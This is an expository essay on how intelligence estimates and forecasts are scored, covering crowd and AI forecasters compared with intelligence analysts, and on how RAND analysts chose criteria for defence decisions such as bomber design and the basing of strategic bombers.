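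Agencies also don't have to put numbers in their estimates. They can record the numbers internally, as the Canadians did, or check whether events called "likely" happen more often than those called "an even chance". A CIA official once guessed that scoring nearly twenty years of estimates would mean checking at least 25,000 judgments. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that four people could keep up by checking one judgment a day each. If they worked only on weekdays, it would take about five people, which is still a small staff.

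The objection that scoring would distort analysis is harder to dismiss. The Brier score gives analysts no reason to misstate a probability, but they could still improve their average scores by forecasting things that everybody knows. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest comparing only analysts who work on similar subjects, and rating the priority of each question in advance. They add that incentives are already bad, since offices may reward analysts for the number of papers they publish or for getting into the president's daily briefing. These replies are reasonable but incomplete, because someone other than the analyst also has to choose the questions. NIEs have an advantage here, because requesters and the terms of reference largely determine what they cover.

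Warnings raise a different problem, because a forecast of a likely attack will look wrong if it leads the government to prevent the attack. Lehner and colleagues propose sorting forecasts by whether they plausibly influenced events and comparing the two groups' scores. This would help in assessing average accuracy, but accuracy matters most for the few warnings that governments act on most forcefully, and nobody can observe what would have happened without that action.

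The main alternative is to review how well analysts reasoned, which agencies already do under ICD 203, but such reviews are less objective than they sound. In *Better Together*, fifteen raters used the directive's criteria to grade 64 reports on hypothetical problems. They disagreed so much that the paper recommends using at least three raters for each report. Without outcome scores, an agency also can't tell whether reports with good grades are more accurate.

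### Judgments that nobody can score soon

Rare events produce too little feedback to score estimates of them well. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of a nuclear accident at 1 percent and another at 10 percent. The chance of ten years without an accident is about 90 percent on the first estimate and 35 percent on the second, so a quiet decade favors the first analyst by only 2.6 to 1. If the estimates are 1 percent and 0.1 percent, the same decade provides almost no evidence for either. An agency could pool a hundred unrelated forecasts of 1 percent and check whether about one comes true, but a good result would show that its analysts are good at small probabilities in general, and that skill may not carry over to nuclear accidents.

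Forecasters of distant events may retire before anyone can score them. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) describes forecasts about slow-moving matters such as borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, with horizons of up to 100 years. Some can't be scored until 2097. Short-range scores are only a partial substitute. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, found that accuracy fell faster as the horizon lengthened on topics where expertise had given no advantage at shorter range, so a good record on one subject is a poor guide to long-range forecasts on another.

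Vague judgments can't be scored. One of the NIEs that Lehner and colleagues scored included the judgment that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence" in Iraq. Two years later, one expert thought this was definitely false and another couldn't answer, because it was unclear what "major driver" meant. Imprecise wording was also a major reason the 2017 Canadian study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, left 1,609 forecasts uncoded.

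Better drafting can make some estimates scorable. "Assad will likely fall soon" can be scored if the analyst replaces "soon" with a date. But a claim about what a leader wants may stay unverifiable even after the leader has died and the archives have opened. Analysts can break such a claim into forecasts of things they can count, such as the tankers that Soviet bombers would have needed to reach the United States, and score those. They still have to judge how much the tankers reveal about Soviet aims, and scoring the forecasts doesn't directly test that judgment.

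## Crowd forecasters compared with intelligence analysts

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, ran the forecasting tournament that Friedman and colleagues later used to test verbal scales. Five teams from universities and industry competed on hundreds of questions, which a control group also answered. IARPA wanted new ways to make accurate forecasts, and it had reason to look outside the agencies. *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, a Good Authority article by members of one team, cites an earlier long-term study in which people often struggled to beat simple actuarial models even in their own fields.

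Most questions concerned events more than a month but less than a year away, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019). One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The organizers chose questions whose reasonable answers would lie between 10 and 90 percent, which left out the rare disasters that worry governments most.

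Forecasters could revise their answers as news came in, and the organizers averaged their Brier scores over the days a question stayed open. The organizers used the version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so someone who always says 50 percent on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

### The Good Judgment Project

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers online, most of them American, male and well educated. By Tetlock's account, the project beat the control group, with Brier scores 60 percent lower in the first year and 78 percent lower in the second.

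Some volunteers, chosen at random, received about an hour of training. They learned, among other things, to start from a comparison class, a set of similar past cases. Someone answering the South China Sea question would first count how many recent years had a deadly clash there, then ask what was different about 2013. Trained volunteers were more accurate than untrained ones in all four years. They also made more forecasts per question, so part of the gain may have come from extra effort. Of the principles that volunteers recorded using, only comparison classes were associated with significantly better scores.

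The project also put volunteers in teams, which were on average 23 percent more accurate than individuals. Each year's superforecasters, the top 2 percent, worked together the next year. About 70 percent of them kept that rank from one year to the next, compared with about 2 percent if the ranking had been pure luck. Superforecasters forecasting 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers forecasting 100 days ahead, at least on this kind of question.

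Finally, the project combined its volunteers' answers into one forecast. It gave more weight to people with better records, and then it extremized the result, which means moving it away from 50 percent. A common formula turns an average probability p into

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where a is a number greater than 1. With an average of 0.7 and a = 2.5, the top line is 0.7^2.5, or 0.410, and 0.3^2.5 is 0.049. The extremized forecast is 0.410 / 0.459, or about 0.89.

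This makes sense if each forecaster has only part of the evidence. The formula raises the odds to the power a. An average of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3. If two people start from even odds and each has a separate piece of evidence that justifies 7 to 3, their combined evidence justifies a forecast of 84 percent. With three such people, it justifies 93 percent. Setting a at 2.5 therefore treats the crowd as if it had between two and three independent pieces of evidence. If everyone has read the same news story, a should be 1, which leaves the average unchanged.

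The project's statisticians tuned the extremizing exponent for accuracy, which works as long as forecasters' information overlaps about as much on new questions as it did on old ones. If every forecaster had relied on Curveball and put the chance of mobile weapons plants at 70 percent, extremizing would have raised the crowd's forecast to 89 percent. Overlapping information may also explain why extremizing and similar adjustments do little for superforecasters, who already share what they know.

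### The claim that amateurs beat analysts by 30 percent

On November 1, 2013, David Ignatius wrote in his *Washington Post* column that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30 percent better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secrets. Many people have since cited this as proof that gifted amateurs can forecast better than the CIA.

The usual evidence that crowd forecasters outperform intelligence analysts is a paper that Seth Goldstein, IARPA's program manager, and colleagues circulated in 2015. They compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market that the intelligence agencies ran on a classified network. In such a market, participants use points to trade shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share pays 100 points, a price of 70 implies a 70 percent chance of the event. On 139 questions that ran from the fall of 2013 to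 the early summer of 2014, the project's best method had an error of about 0.15, which was 34.7 percent lower than the analysts' market's error of about 0.23.

Ignatius can't have taken his figure from the finished comparison. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, point out that fewer than a fifth of its questions had closed when his column appeared. They suggest that he may have seen results from the year before. Christian Ruhl, who has co-written a white paper on forecasting in government, says that someone leaked results from the tournament to Ignatius.

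In their 2022 review of the evidence, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research object mainly that the two sides combined their forecasts differently. The project's best method weighted volunteers by past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results, then pushed the combined probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent. The analysts' forecasts were combined only through a prediction market, which apparently had few trades. The project's market for its own volunteers did about as well as the analysts' market, and a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. Nobody applied the project's best method to the analysts' forecasts, so nobody knows how much of the 34.7 percent came from the people and how much from the algorithm.

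Goldstein and colleagues also picked the best method after seeing the results, although several others came within 2 percent of it. The scoring may have helped the volunteers too. Suppose a question asks whether an event will happen by December. If it happens in the first week, the forecasts from those first few days make up the whole score, but if it never happens, they are only a small part of it. A forecaster can therefore improve her score by starting with a higher probability than she believes. The project rewarded its volunteers under this rule, while the analysts' market used a different one.

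The winning pool mixed thousands of ordinary volunteers with a few dozen superforecasters. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues wrote in 2017 that superforecasters had beaten the analysts by roughly 30 percent, and Yagudin relied on that statement until Good Judgment confirmed the pool's makeup. The company had also mistakenly credited superforecasters on its own website, and there is little reason to doubt a correction that weakens its advertising. A year later, the project ran a market for superforecasters only and found no significant difference in accuracy between that market and the mixed pool. This is indirect evidence that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts' market, but nobody compared the two directly.

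The comparison of the two markets is the fairest part of the study, and it is still uncomfortable for the agencies, because volunteers without security clearances roughly matched people who could read secret reports. But the people trading in the analysts' market were not necessarily experts on the questions. Ruhl's example is a specialist in the Horn of Africa forecasting the price of the ruble, perhaps as a break from work. Secret information also helps more with some questions than with others. In early 2022, American agencies had intelligence about Russia's plan to invade Ukraine, which Moscow was publicly denying, and outsiders would have struggled to match that advantage by counting past cases.

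### Analysts' reports against their colleagues' market

Most analysts write reports instead of trading shares. In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner published a comparison of such reports with the same classified market. They chose 41 reports, each reflecting the agreed views of leading experts from several agencies, and turned 99 forecasts in them into questions for the market. A passage about a country's growing risk of widespread violence might become a question about whether two named groups would fight a battle with at least 100 deaths in a week. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports then read them and judged what probability each report implied.

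These probabilities missed the outcome by 0.42 on average, compared with 0.30 for the market's probabilities on the same days. The market could draw on later news, because the questions were posted between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. But when the readers also allowed for recent events, their average error fell only to 0.39. The market's lead was also smaller where the delay was longer, whereas it should have been larger if later news explained it.

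Vague wording probably accounts for some of the gap. Two or more readers answered 83 of the questions, and on 22 of those their readings of the same report differed by at least 50 percentage points. David Mandel, who had scored the Canadian forecasts, replied in *Too soon to tell* (2019) that the study was not enough to show that the market was better. He found that readers whose own forecasts were accurate also drew accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers, so the study may have measured the readers as much as the reports. Policymakers also have to interpret the wording, so the result is relevant to what they learn from a report, but it is a poor guide to what the analysts knew.

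The reports were still useful for forecasting. In 37 cases, a reader moved his own probability away from a report's forecast after reading it. One reader began at 60 percent, took the report to imply 75 percent, and went down to 25. The change made the reader more accurate in 32 of these cases. This is a small part of the data, but it suggests that the reports explained the forces at work better than they predicted the outcome. Stastny and Lehner proposed using crowds to forecast what will happen and written analysis to explain why.

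Crowd forecasts have nevertheless seldom fed into NIEs, which is unsurprising given how the two work. ICD 203 requires analysts to describe their sources, state their assumptions and argue for their conclusions, and nobody can do that for a market price that several hundred colleagues reached by trading. The director, who is responsible for the estimate, would still have to defend it to the president. Many NIE questions also don't suit a market, which needs an event that either happens by a certain date or doesn't. People who request an NIE often want to know a foreign leader's goals, or how a weapons program will develop over several years.

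Secrecy makes prediction markets less reliable, because only people with the right clearances can trade on a sensitive subject, and prices are unreliable when few people trade. Ruhl argues that classified markets need algorithms to make up for the missing traders. Polls that combine people's stated probabilities are less affected by low participation, and Leech and Yagudin think they generally beat markets with few traders.

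Congress is considering limits on intelligence staff's participation in prediction markets. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) summarizes section 615 of the bill, which would bar employees and contractors from markets related to nonpublic information they could see because of their jobs. The ban would continue for two years after they left. The obvious aim is to stop people from betting on secrets, but the committee's summary mentions no exception for internal markets, which are useful because their traders have nonpublic information. Another section of the bill would write ICD 203's analytic standards into law.

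### Long-range questions and the 2022 tournament

All these comparisons used questions that closed within about a year. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some questions looked as far ahead as 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Participants had four months to discuss their reasons and were given incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's forecasts much.

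Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers, which the institute reviewed in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
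| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists did better on every row, but this is weaker evidence in their favor than it may appear, because all four results depend on how fast language models improved. If the results amount to a single surprise, the evidence favors the specialists by only 2 to 1 or perhaps 4 to 1. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two columns would favor them by about 65 to 1.

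The specialists' more accurate forecasts on AI could reflect knowledge of the field or just a habit of expecting technology to advance quickly. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters on climate technology, but their forecasts there were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. The specialists also expected almost twice as much carbon capture from the air as the superforecasters did, and both forecasts were far too high.

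Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts but still did not beat the trend rule.

The researchers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. They found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their views on the risks by 2100. Even a strong correlation would have shown only that good short-range forecasters leaned one way on the risks, not that they were also good at forecasting those risks. More questions close in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1 percent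 chance and the specialists 9 percent.

More recent forecasts of AI have erred in the same direction. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with predictions by several groups, including a panel that the institute runs. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026.

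Todd adds that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. This matters for forecasts of catastrophe, which depend on what people do with AI systems as well as on how capable the systems are. The results since 2022 count heavily against a superforecaster's view that catastrophe is unlikely because AI will improve slowly, but much less against the view that progress will be fast and governments and companies will respond well.

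### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too, and they have improved quickly. In October 2025 the institute reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model it had tested scored 0.101 on ForecastBench, its test for AI forecasters, while superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better). It projected that models would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

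Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but its complaints about the test are specific. The human scores come from a single round in 2024, when the superforecasters seldom updated their answers and worked largely alone, without the teamwork that had helped in IARPA's tournament. The institute concedes that its adjustment for the age of those scores becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for the fall of 2026.

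A subtler problem is that forecasters can copy market prices. About half of ForecastBench's question types come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters can see the current price. An earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested the entrants against those prices and found that none reliably beat them. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. If both mostly follow the price, we can learn little about the judgment of either from their similar scores.

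The forecasting platform Metaculus provides a better comparison because it tests people and AI systems in the same season. In its spring 2026 round, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions against a team of ten AI systems, or bots, chosen for their performance on other questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports that the professionals won the next round by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. Four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot. Selection mattered for the bots as it had for the volunteers, since a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points. In a separate open contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an AI took first place for the first time in 2026, according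 to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

The best AI systems are now about as good as the best people at forecasting ordinary short-range questions. They could give an intelligence agency cheap forecasts on thousands of questions without thousands of traders with security clearances. But AI forecasters share some human weaknesses. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

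Alexander also reports that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens first, when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Policymakers need answers to such questions, but even a good conditional forecast can mislead them. Cities with more crime may hire more police, so a forecaster can correctly predict high crime where hiring is high without knowing whether the hiring reduces crime. Nobody can rerun a city's history without the extra police, so the institute's researchers are testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a computer strategy game. There they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

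## Choosing objectives and criteria in systems analysis

Someone who knew the exact results of each possible decision would still have to choose among those results. A systems analysis needs a rule for making that choice, and RAND's economists came to think that picking the rule was often the hardest part of the work.

RAND taught that an analysis has five parts, set out in Quade and Boucher's book. The objective is what the decision-maker wants to achieve, such as being able to destroy Soviet industry if war comes. The alternatives are the possible ways to achieve it, perhaps bombers based at home, bombers based overseas, or missiles. The costs are whatever each alternative uses up that could have served another purpose. The model, which may be a set of equations, a computer program or a war game, lets analysts predict what each alternative would cost and achieve. The criterion is the test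 they use to rank the alternatives, such as "the most targets destroyed for $10 billion".

Analysts often have to reconsider the objective after seeing their results, which may show that it was a bad one. Wohlstetter (1958), in *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, a lecture for a RAND course, gave the example of a nuclear-powered bomber. The Air Force might require that the crew absorb no more than 0.2 roentgens of radiation an hour. Meeting that limit takes a heavy shield, and carrying the shield adds much more to the aircraft's weight than the shield itself weighs. The limit is so strict because crews are expected to fly the bomber often in peacetime, as they fly ordinary ones. An analyst who works out how much weight the shield adds therefore has a reason to ask whether crews need to fly the bomber that often. The contractor who designs the aircraft must take the requirement as given,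 but Wohlstetter thought that the Air Force and its analysts should keep questioning it.

### Measures that stand in for goals

Wohlstetter used traffic policing to show how two measures that both sound like good policing can lead to opposite tactics. If a city that wants safer roads judges its traffic police by the number of speeders they catch, their best tactic is to hide and wait. If the city counts accidents instead, a police car in plain view may work better, although the officers will catch fewer speeders.

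In *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (1953), Roland McKean, another RAND economist, explained why the problem is so common. He described a criterion as a practical substitute for what the decision-maker really wants. A firm wants profits and a government wants the welfare of its people, but nobody can trace the effect of each decision on those goals. Analysts instead use something they can measure and hope that it rises and falls with the real goal. AI developers use benchmark scores in much the same way.

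Military analysts also have difficulty comparing gains with costs, because the two come in different units. Hitch and McKean (1960), in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, wrote that the best system is in principle the one whose gains exceed its costs by the most. But there is no accepted way to subtract dollars or lost aircraft from enemy targets destroyed.

### Paxson's bombing study

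Edwin Paxson, the mathematician who named systems analysis, took charge of RAND's study of strategic bombing in 1947. He and several of his colleagues hoped to create a mathematical science of war, and he set out to put every part of an atomic attack on Soviet industry into equations. *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (Watts, 2017) describes how the work kept growing. Just finding the best aircraft would have taken well over a hundred equations. A model of duels between bombers and fighters gave the fighter a 60 percent chance of a kill from a position where the actual rate in World War II had been 2 percent.

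In 1949, with an Air Force deadline approaching, Paxson narrowed the question. He assumed a fixed amount of fissile material and a fixed sum of money to buy and run a bomber force for four years, and asked which bombs and aircraft would do the most damage in an initial strike. Even so, the report of March 1950 covered at least 400,000 combinations of bomb and bomber.

Paxson's team ranked the options by damage for the fixed cost, damage per pound of aircraft lost, and damage per crew lost. On all three measures, the best option was a turboprop, a propeller aircraft with turbine engines, rather than a jet. It was cheap, had a good range without refueling, and could perform just well enough to bomb the main Soviet industries once. But the best turboprop weighed about 170,000 pounds when ranked by damage per crew lost, and about 107,000 pounds on the other two measures. One likely reason is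 that counting only crews ignores the added cost of a bigger aircraft.

The team left out a good deal that mattered to the Air Force. They gave no credit for surviving bombers' ability to fly again after the first strike. They assumed the United States would have only atomic bombs as late as 1960, but it tested its first hydrogen device in 1952. They also didn't consider a limited strike meant to halt a Soviet offensive in Europe, or an attack on Soviet nuclear forces instead of industry.

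The Air Force rejected the recommendation. It had already ordered 87 B-47 jet bombers and settled on an all-jet design for the B-52. In June 1950 General George Kenney of the Air University complained to the chief of staff about RAND's "budget" bombers. Kenney's staff argued that jets would be more efficient if the Air Force had more money, and would probably also look better if later missions were counted. North Korea invaded the South that month. President Truman had proposed $14.3 billion for defense in the 1950 fiscal year, and the Defense Department received more than $47 billion for 1951.

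Watts thinks the Air Force was right and cites the B-52, which is still flying. That is weak evidence against turboprops in general, since the Soviet Tu-95, a turboprop bomber of the same era, has lasted about as long. The criticism about money is stronger, because if the best aircraft changes when the budget grows, the Air Force needed to know that before deciding whether to give up its jets.

### Suboptimization and the size of convoys

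Charles Hitch, who ran RAND's economics department, thought that analysts in general were careless about criteria. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, Hitch (1953) complained that they usually adopted the first plausible measure that came to mind, and that if several did, they tried them all and compromised among the answers.

McKean was particularly concerned with suboptimization, which means choosing the best option by a lower-level criterion. Every large organization has to do this, because nobody at the top can make all the decisions. A sales department might try to maximize sales per dollar of selling expense, and an office that issues licenses might count licenses per dollar spent. But a department could do better by its own criterion while making the whole organization worse off, as when the sales department in McKean's example cuts the firm's profits.

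Hitch illustrated this with the merchant convoys of World War II. According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, British analysts had found that the number of ships sunk did not depend on the convoy's size. If submarines sink three ships whether a convoy has 30 ships or 60, merging two convoys of 30 halves the losses. The merged convoy also has more escorts, which can sink more submarines. An analyst who looks only at the ratio of submarines sunk to merchant ships lost will therefore want convoys to be as large as possible.

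The navies were fighting submarines to get cargo across the ocean. *ASW Part II*, a US Navy analysis of the submarine war, points out that evasive routes keep ships away from submarines but also slow the ships down, so submarines can delay cargo even if they sink nothing. Large convoys cause delays too, because ships wait in port while the others assemble, sail at the speed of the slowest, and then all need unloading at once.

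These invented figures show how the delay can matter. Suppose that submarines sink one ship from each convoy on its way to port, whatever the convoy's size, and that each ship makes two fewer voyages a year if the convoy's size is doubled.

| For every 100 ships at the start of the year | Convoys of 40 | Convoys of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses per voyage | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Voyages in the year | 8 | 6 |
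| Ships lost in the year | 18 | 7 |
| Cargoes delivered | 715 | 574 |

The larger convoys lose less than half as many ships but deliver 20 percent less cargo. With these loss rates, they would deliver more in the first year only if each ship missed less than about half a voyage because of the delay. The better convoy size also depends on how fast shipyards can replace the losses and how soon the armies need the supplies, and an analyst who studies only battles with submarines has no reason to ask about either.

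The Allies may still have been right to use larger convoys, since the real delays could have been small. They could also watch the results and change the policy within months, whereas the Air Force, as Watts points out, would have to keep the bomber it chose for 10 or 15 years.

### Common errors and the trouble with ratios

Hitch and McKean's book lists four common errors in choosing a criterion. Most of the examples in the table are adapted from McKean's 1953 talk, in which a machinery firm compares ways of delivering parts to its customers.

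| Error | How the firm could make it |
|---|---|
| Overlooking the absolute size of the gain or cost | It picks the method that delivers the most parts per dollar, although that method can reach only a few customers. |
| Setting the gain or cost at the wrong size | It looks for the cheapest way to deliver within 48 hours, although customers would accept four days. |
| Neglecting spillovers, the effects on other operations | It ignores the advertising it could put on its own trucks, or the higher rail charges for goods left to travel in part-filled cars. |
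| Using the wrong concept of gain or cost | It charges for trucks it already owns at their purchase price instead of what another department could do with them. |

McKean later added others, such as ignoring uncertainty and the timing of gains and costs. He also warned against "overdetermined" tests, such as a general's request for the most damage at the least cost. These two goals usually conflict, because the least costly choice is to buy nothing.

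The first error in the table often comes from using a ratio. Suppose one bombing system can destroy 10 targets for $1 billion, and another can destroy 80 for $10 billion. The small system destroys more targets per billion dollars (10 versus 8), but it fails if the United States must be able to destroy 60 targets. McKean used a similar example in 1964, which Watts quotes, and said that choosing by the ratio might "merely invite and lose a war inexpensively".

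A ratio is a safe guide only when analysts can scale an option up or down without changing its cost per target. If buying six of the small systems would destroy 60 targets for $6 billion, the ratio leads to the right choice. But often an option can't be scaled up this way. The small system might consist of old bombers that nobody makes any more, or it might be cheap because it can reach only the 10 targets nearest the border.

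Analysts could avoid the problem by subtracting costs from gains if they could put a dollar value on a destroyed target. The large system destroys 70 more targets than the small one and costs $9 billion more, or about $129 million for each extra target. It is the better choice only if destroying a target is worth more than that. Analysts turn to ratios because nobody has such a figure.

The choice of unit for comparing costs can also introduce an unstated assumption. In *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) made a rough comparison of B-47s based overseas with B-47s that flew from the United States and refueled on the ground along the way. The two arrangements cost about the same per bomber, but flying from the United States cost about two and a half times as much per sortie, or combat flight, because bombers that have farther to go fly fewer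 missions a month. Cost per bomber is the relevant figure for a war that consists of one strike, and cost per sortie is more relevant to a long campaign, so choosing between them requires an assumption about how long the war will last.

### Fixing the budget or the goal

Hitch and McKean's remedy was to fix the budget and look for the system that achieves the most, or fix the goal and look for the system that achieves it at the lowest cost. In the bombing example, with a budget of $10 billion, the large system destroys 80 targets and the small one destroys 10 if it can't be expanded. The small system then can't meet a goal of 60 targets.

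Fixing the budget or the goal prevents the ratio error, but it leaves open what that budget or goal should be. McKean wrote in *Evaluating Alternative Expenditure Programs* (1961) that no budget is correct regardless of what it buys and that no need should be met regardless of cost. Paxson's study shows how much this choice can matter. Watts is only partly right to treat the study's measures as examples of the ratio error, because Paxson had fixed the budget, and dividing the damage by the same sum for every option cannot change their order. Paxson's main ranking still misled, because the budget he had assumed soon tripled and he had counted only the damage from one strike.

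Analysts can reduce this risk by repeating the comparison with several budgets and goals. If the same system comes out best every time, the choice of budget doesn't matter. If the result changes, the decision-maker should know where it changes.

Analysts also need to check the criterion against the goal at the next level up. Suppose they want to protect bombers from a Soviet attack and rank plans by how many aircraft would survive on the ground. Wohlstetter pointed out that the best plan by this criterion might be to take the bombers apart and bury them under concrete in the Antarctic, where they would be safe but could not threaten the Soviet Union. The Air Force wanted its bombers to survive in order to strike back, so a better criterion is how many targets they could destroy, for a given budget, after the enemy has attacked their bases and defended its own territory. RAND's study of bomber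 bases used a criterion of this kind, which Watts regards as well chosen.

### Why no level is final

Even a good criterion serves a higher objective. Wohlstetter compared two imaginary bomber forces. If the United States struck first, the force based overseas would destroy well over three-quarters of the Soviet city targets, and the force based at home about half. If the Soviet Union struck first, it would destroy three-quarters of the overseas force, and the remaining bombers could do little damage. The home force would do nearly as well as before. The overseas force is therefore better for an American first strike, but the home force is better at deterring a Soviet one, and Wohlstetter thought this deterrence was the Air Force's most important objective.

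Even the number of targets destroyed means little until somebody has said why they should be destroyed. Wohlstetter summed up the general problem as "one man's means is another man's objective". RAND's internal memo *A Little Answer and Some Big Questions for the Target Systems Analysis* (1952) criticized earlier bomber studies for using a "heterogeneous assortment" of targets. The best targets for stopping an advance into Western Europe are not the best ones for weakening Soviet industry in a long war.

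Hitch and McKean called attempts to skip intermediate goals and optimize national welfare directly "completely impractical and sterile", and McKean gave the reasons in his talk. An analyst would have to compare every possible use of the money, including things as different as pianos and gumdrops, and allow for every event outside the decision-maker's control. He would also need a formula for welfare that weighed a gain today against a larger but riskier gain in five years, and nobody has one. The analyst therefore has to limit what he considers, and critics later charged that value judgments were hidden in the choice of limits. McKean admitted that there was no general proof that partial optimization leads toward the real goal, and that some partial optimizations might do worse than flipping coins.

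He suggested a more modest analysis when nobody can agree on a single objective. The analyst reports what each option would cost and achieve, as a consumer magazine does for television sets, and leaves the choice to the buyer. For Paxson's bombers, that could have meant showing which aircraft did best at several budgets, after one strike and after three, and against industry and against airfields. But the combinations multiply quickly, as they did in Hitch's example of choosing a bomber, so the analyst still has to decide which ones to show the general.

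## The RAND study of strategic bomber bases

In the summer of 1951 the Air Staff, the planners at Air Force headquarters, asked RAND about bases for strategic bombers. By the usual account, they wanted to know how to acquire, build and maintain overseas airfields at the lowest cost. Answering that question mostly requires comparing sites. Building in the Arctic, for instance, could cost five times as much as building elsewhere.

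Albert Wohlstetter and three colleagues called such differences "locality costs" in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954; RAND R-266) and gave them little attention. They were more interested in "location costs", which depend on a base's distance from the targets, the United States and the enemy. These could change the number of bombers the Air Force had to buy and the cost of the whole bomber force. So they ended up answering a different question: which system of bases would let the force destroy a given set of Soviet targets at the lowest cost while Soviet bombers were attacking those bases?

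They took the aircraft as given, which made the problem much smaller than the one in Edwin Paxson's failed bombing study. For 1956 the Air Force planned a force of about 1,600 B-47s, medium jet bombers that could reach a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refueling. In peacetime most would be stationed at about 30 bases in the United States, and when war broke out nearly all would move overseas and fight from there. The Air Force planned about 82 bases abroad, 32 of them operating bases and the rest staging bases, where bombers would only stop on the way.

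### Four distances

Wohlstetter and colleagues considered the distances from a base to its targets, to a favorable point for entering Soviet air defenses, to its source of supplies, and to the places from which Soviet aircraft could attack it. Moving a base usually improves some of these distances and worsens others.

Bases in the United States were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from the main Soviet industrial targets, so a B-47 flying from home had to refuel on the way. Tankers could refuel it in the air, but at a radius of 3,600 miles a B-47 and its tankers cost three times as much as an unrefueled B-47, and at 5,200 miles ten times as much. Landing to refuel was far cheaper, since a base equipped for it added about 15 percent to the cost of buying a wing of B-47s and running it for three years.

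The shortest routes from the United States to the Soviet Union cross the Arctic, where summer nights are short. The Soviet Union was expected to have more day fighters than night fighters, and it could put the day fighters in the north if it knew that every bomber would come from there. Bombers that stopped at bases around the Soviet border could also enter from the south, in darkness, which would force the defenders to spread out. Air-refueled bombers could avoid some of the fighters by taking a detour. This required more tankers for each bomber, but fewer bombers would be shot down, so the Air Force could do the job with a smaller force and fewer tankers in total than if it had minimized tankers per bomber.

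Supply mattered less than one might expect. Keeping a wing on an overseas operating base cost over 50 percent more than keeping it at home, but once a base was abroad, a few thousand extra miles of shipping made little difference. A base used only for refueling aircraft could store its fuel before the war.

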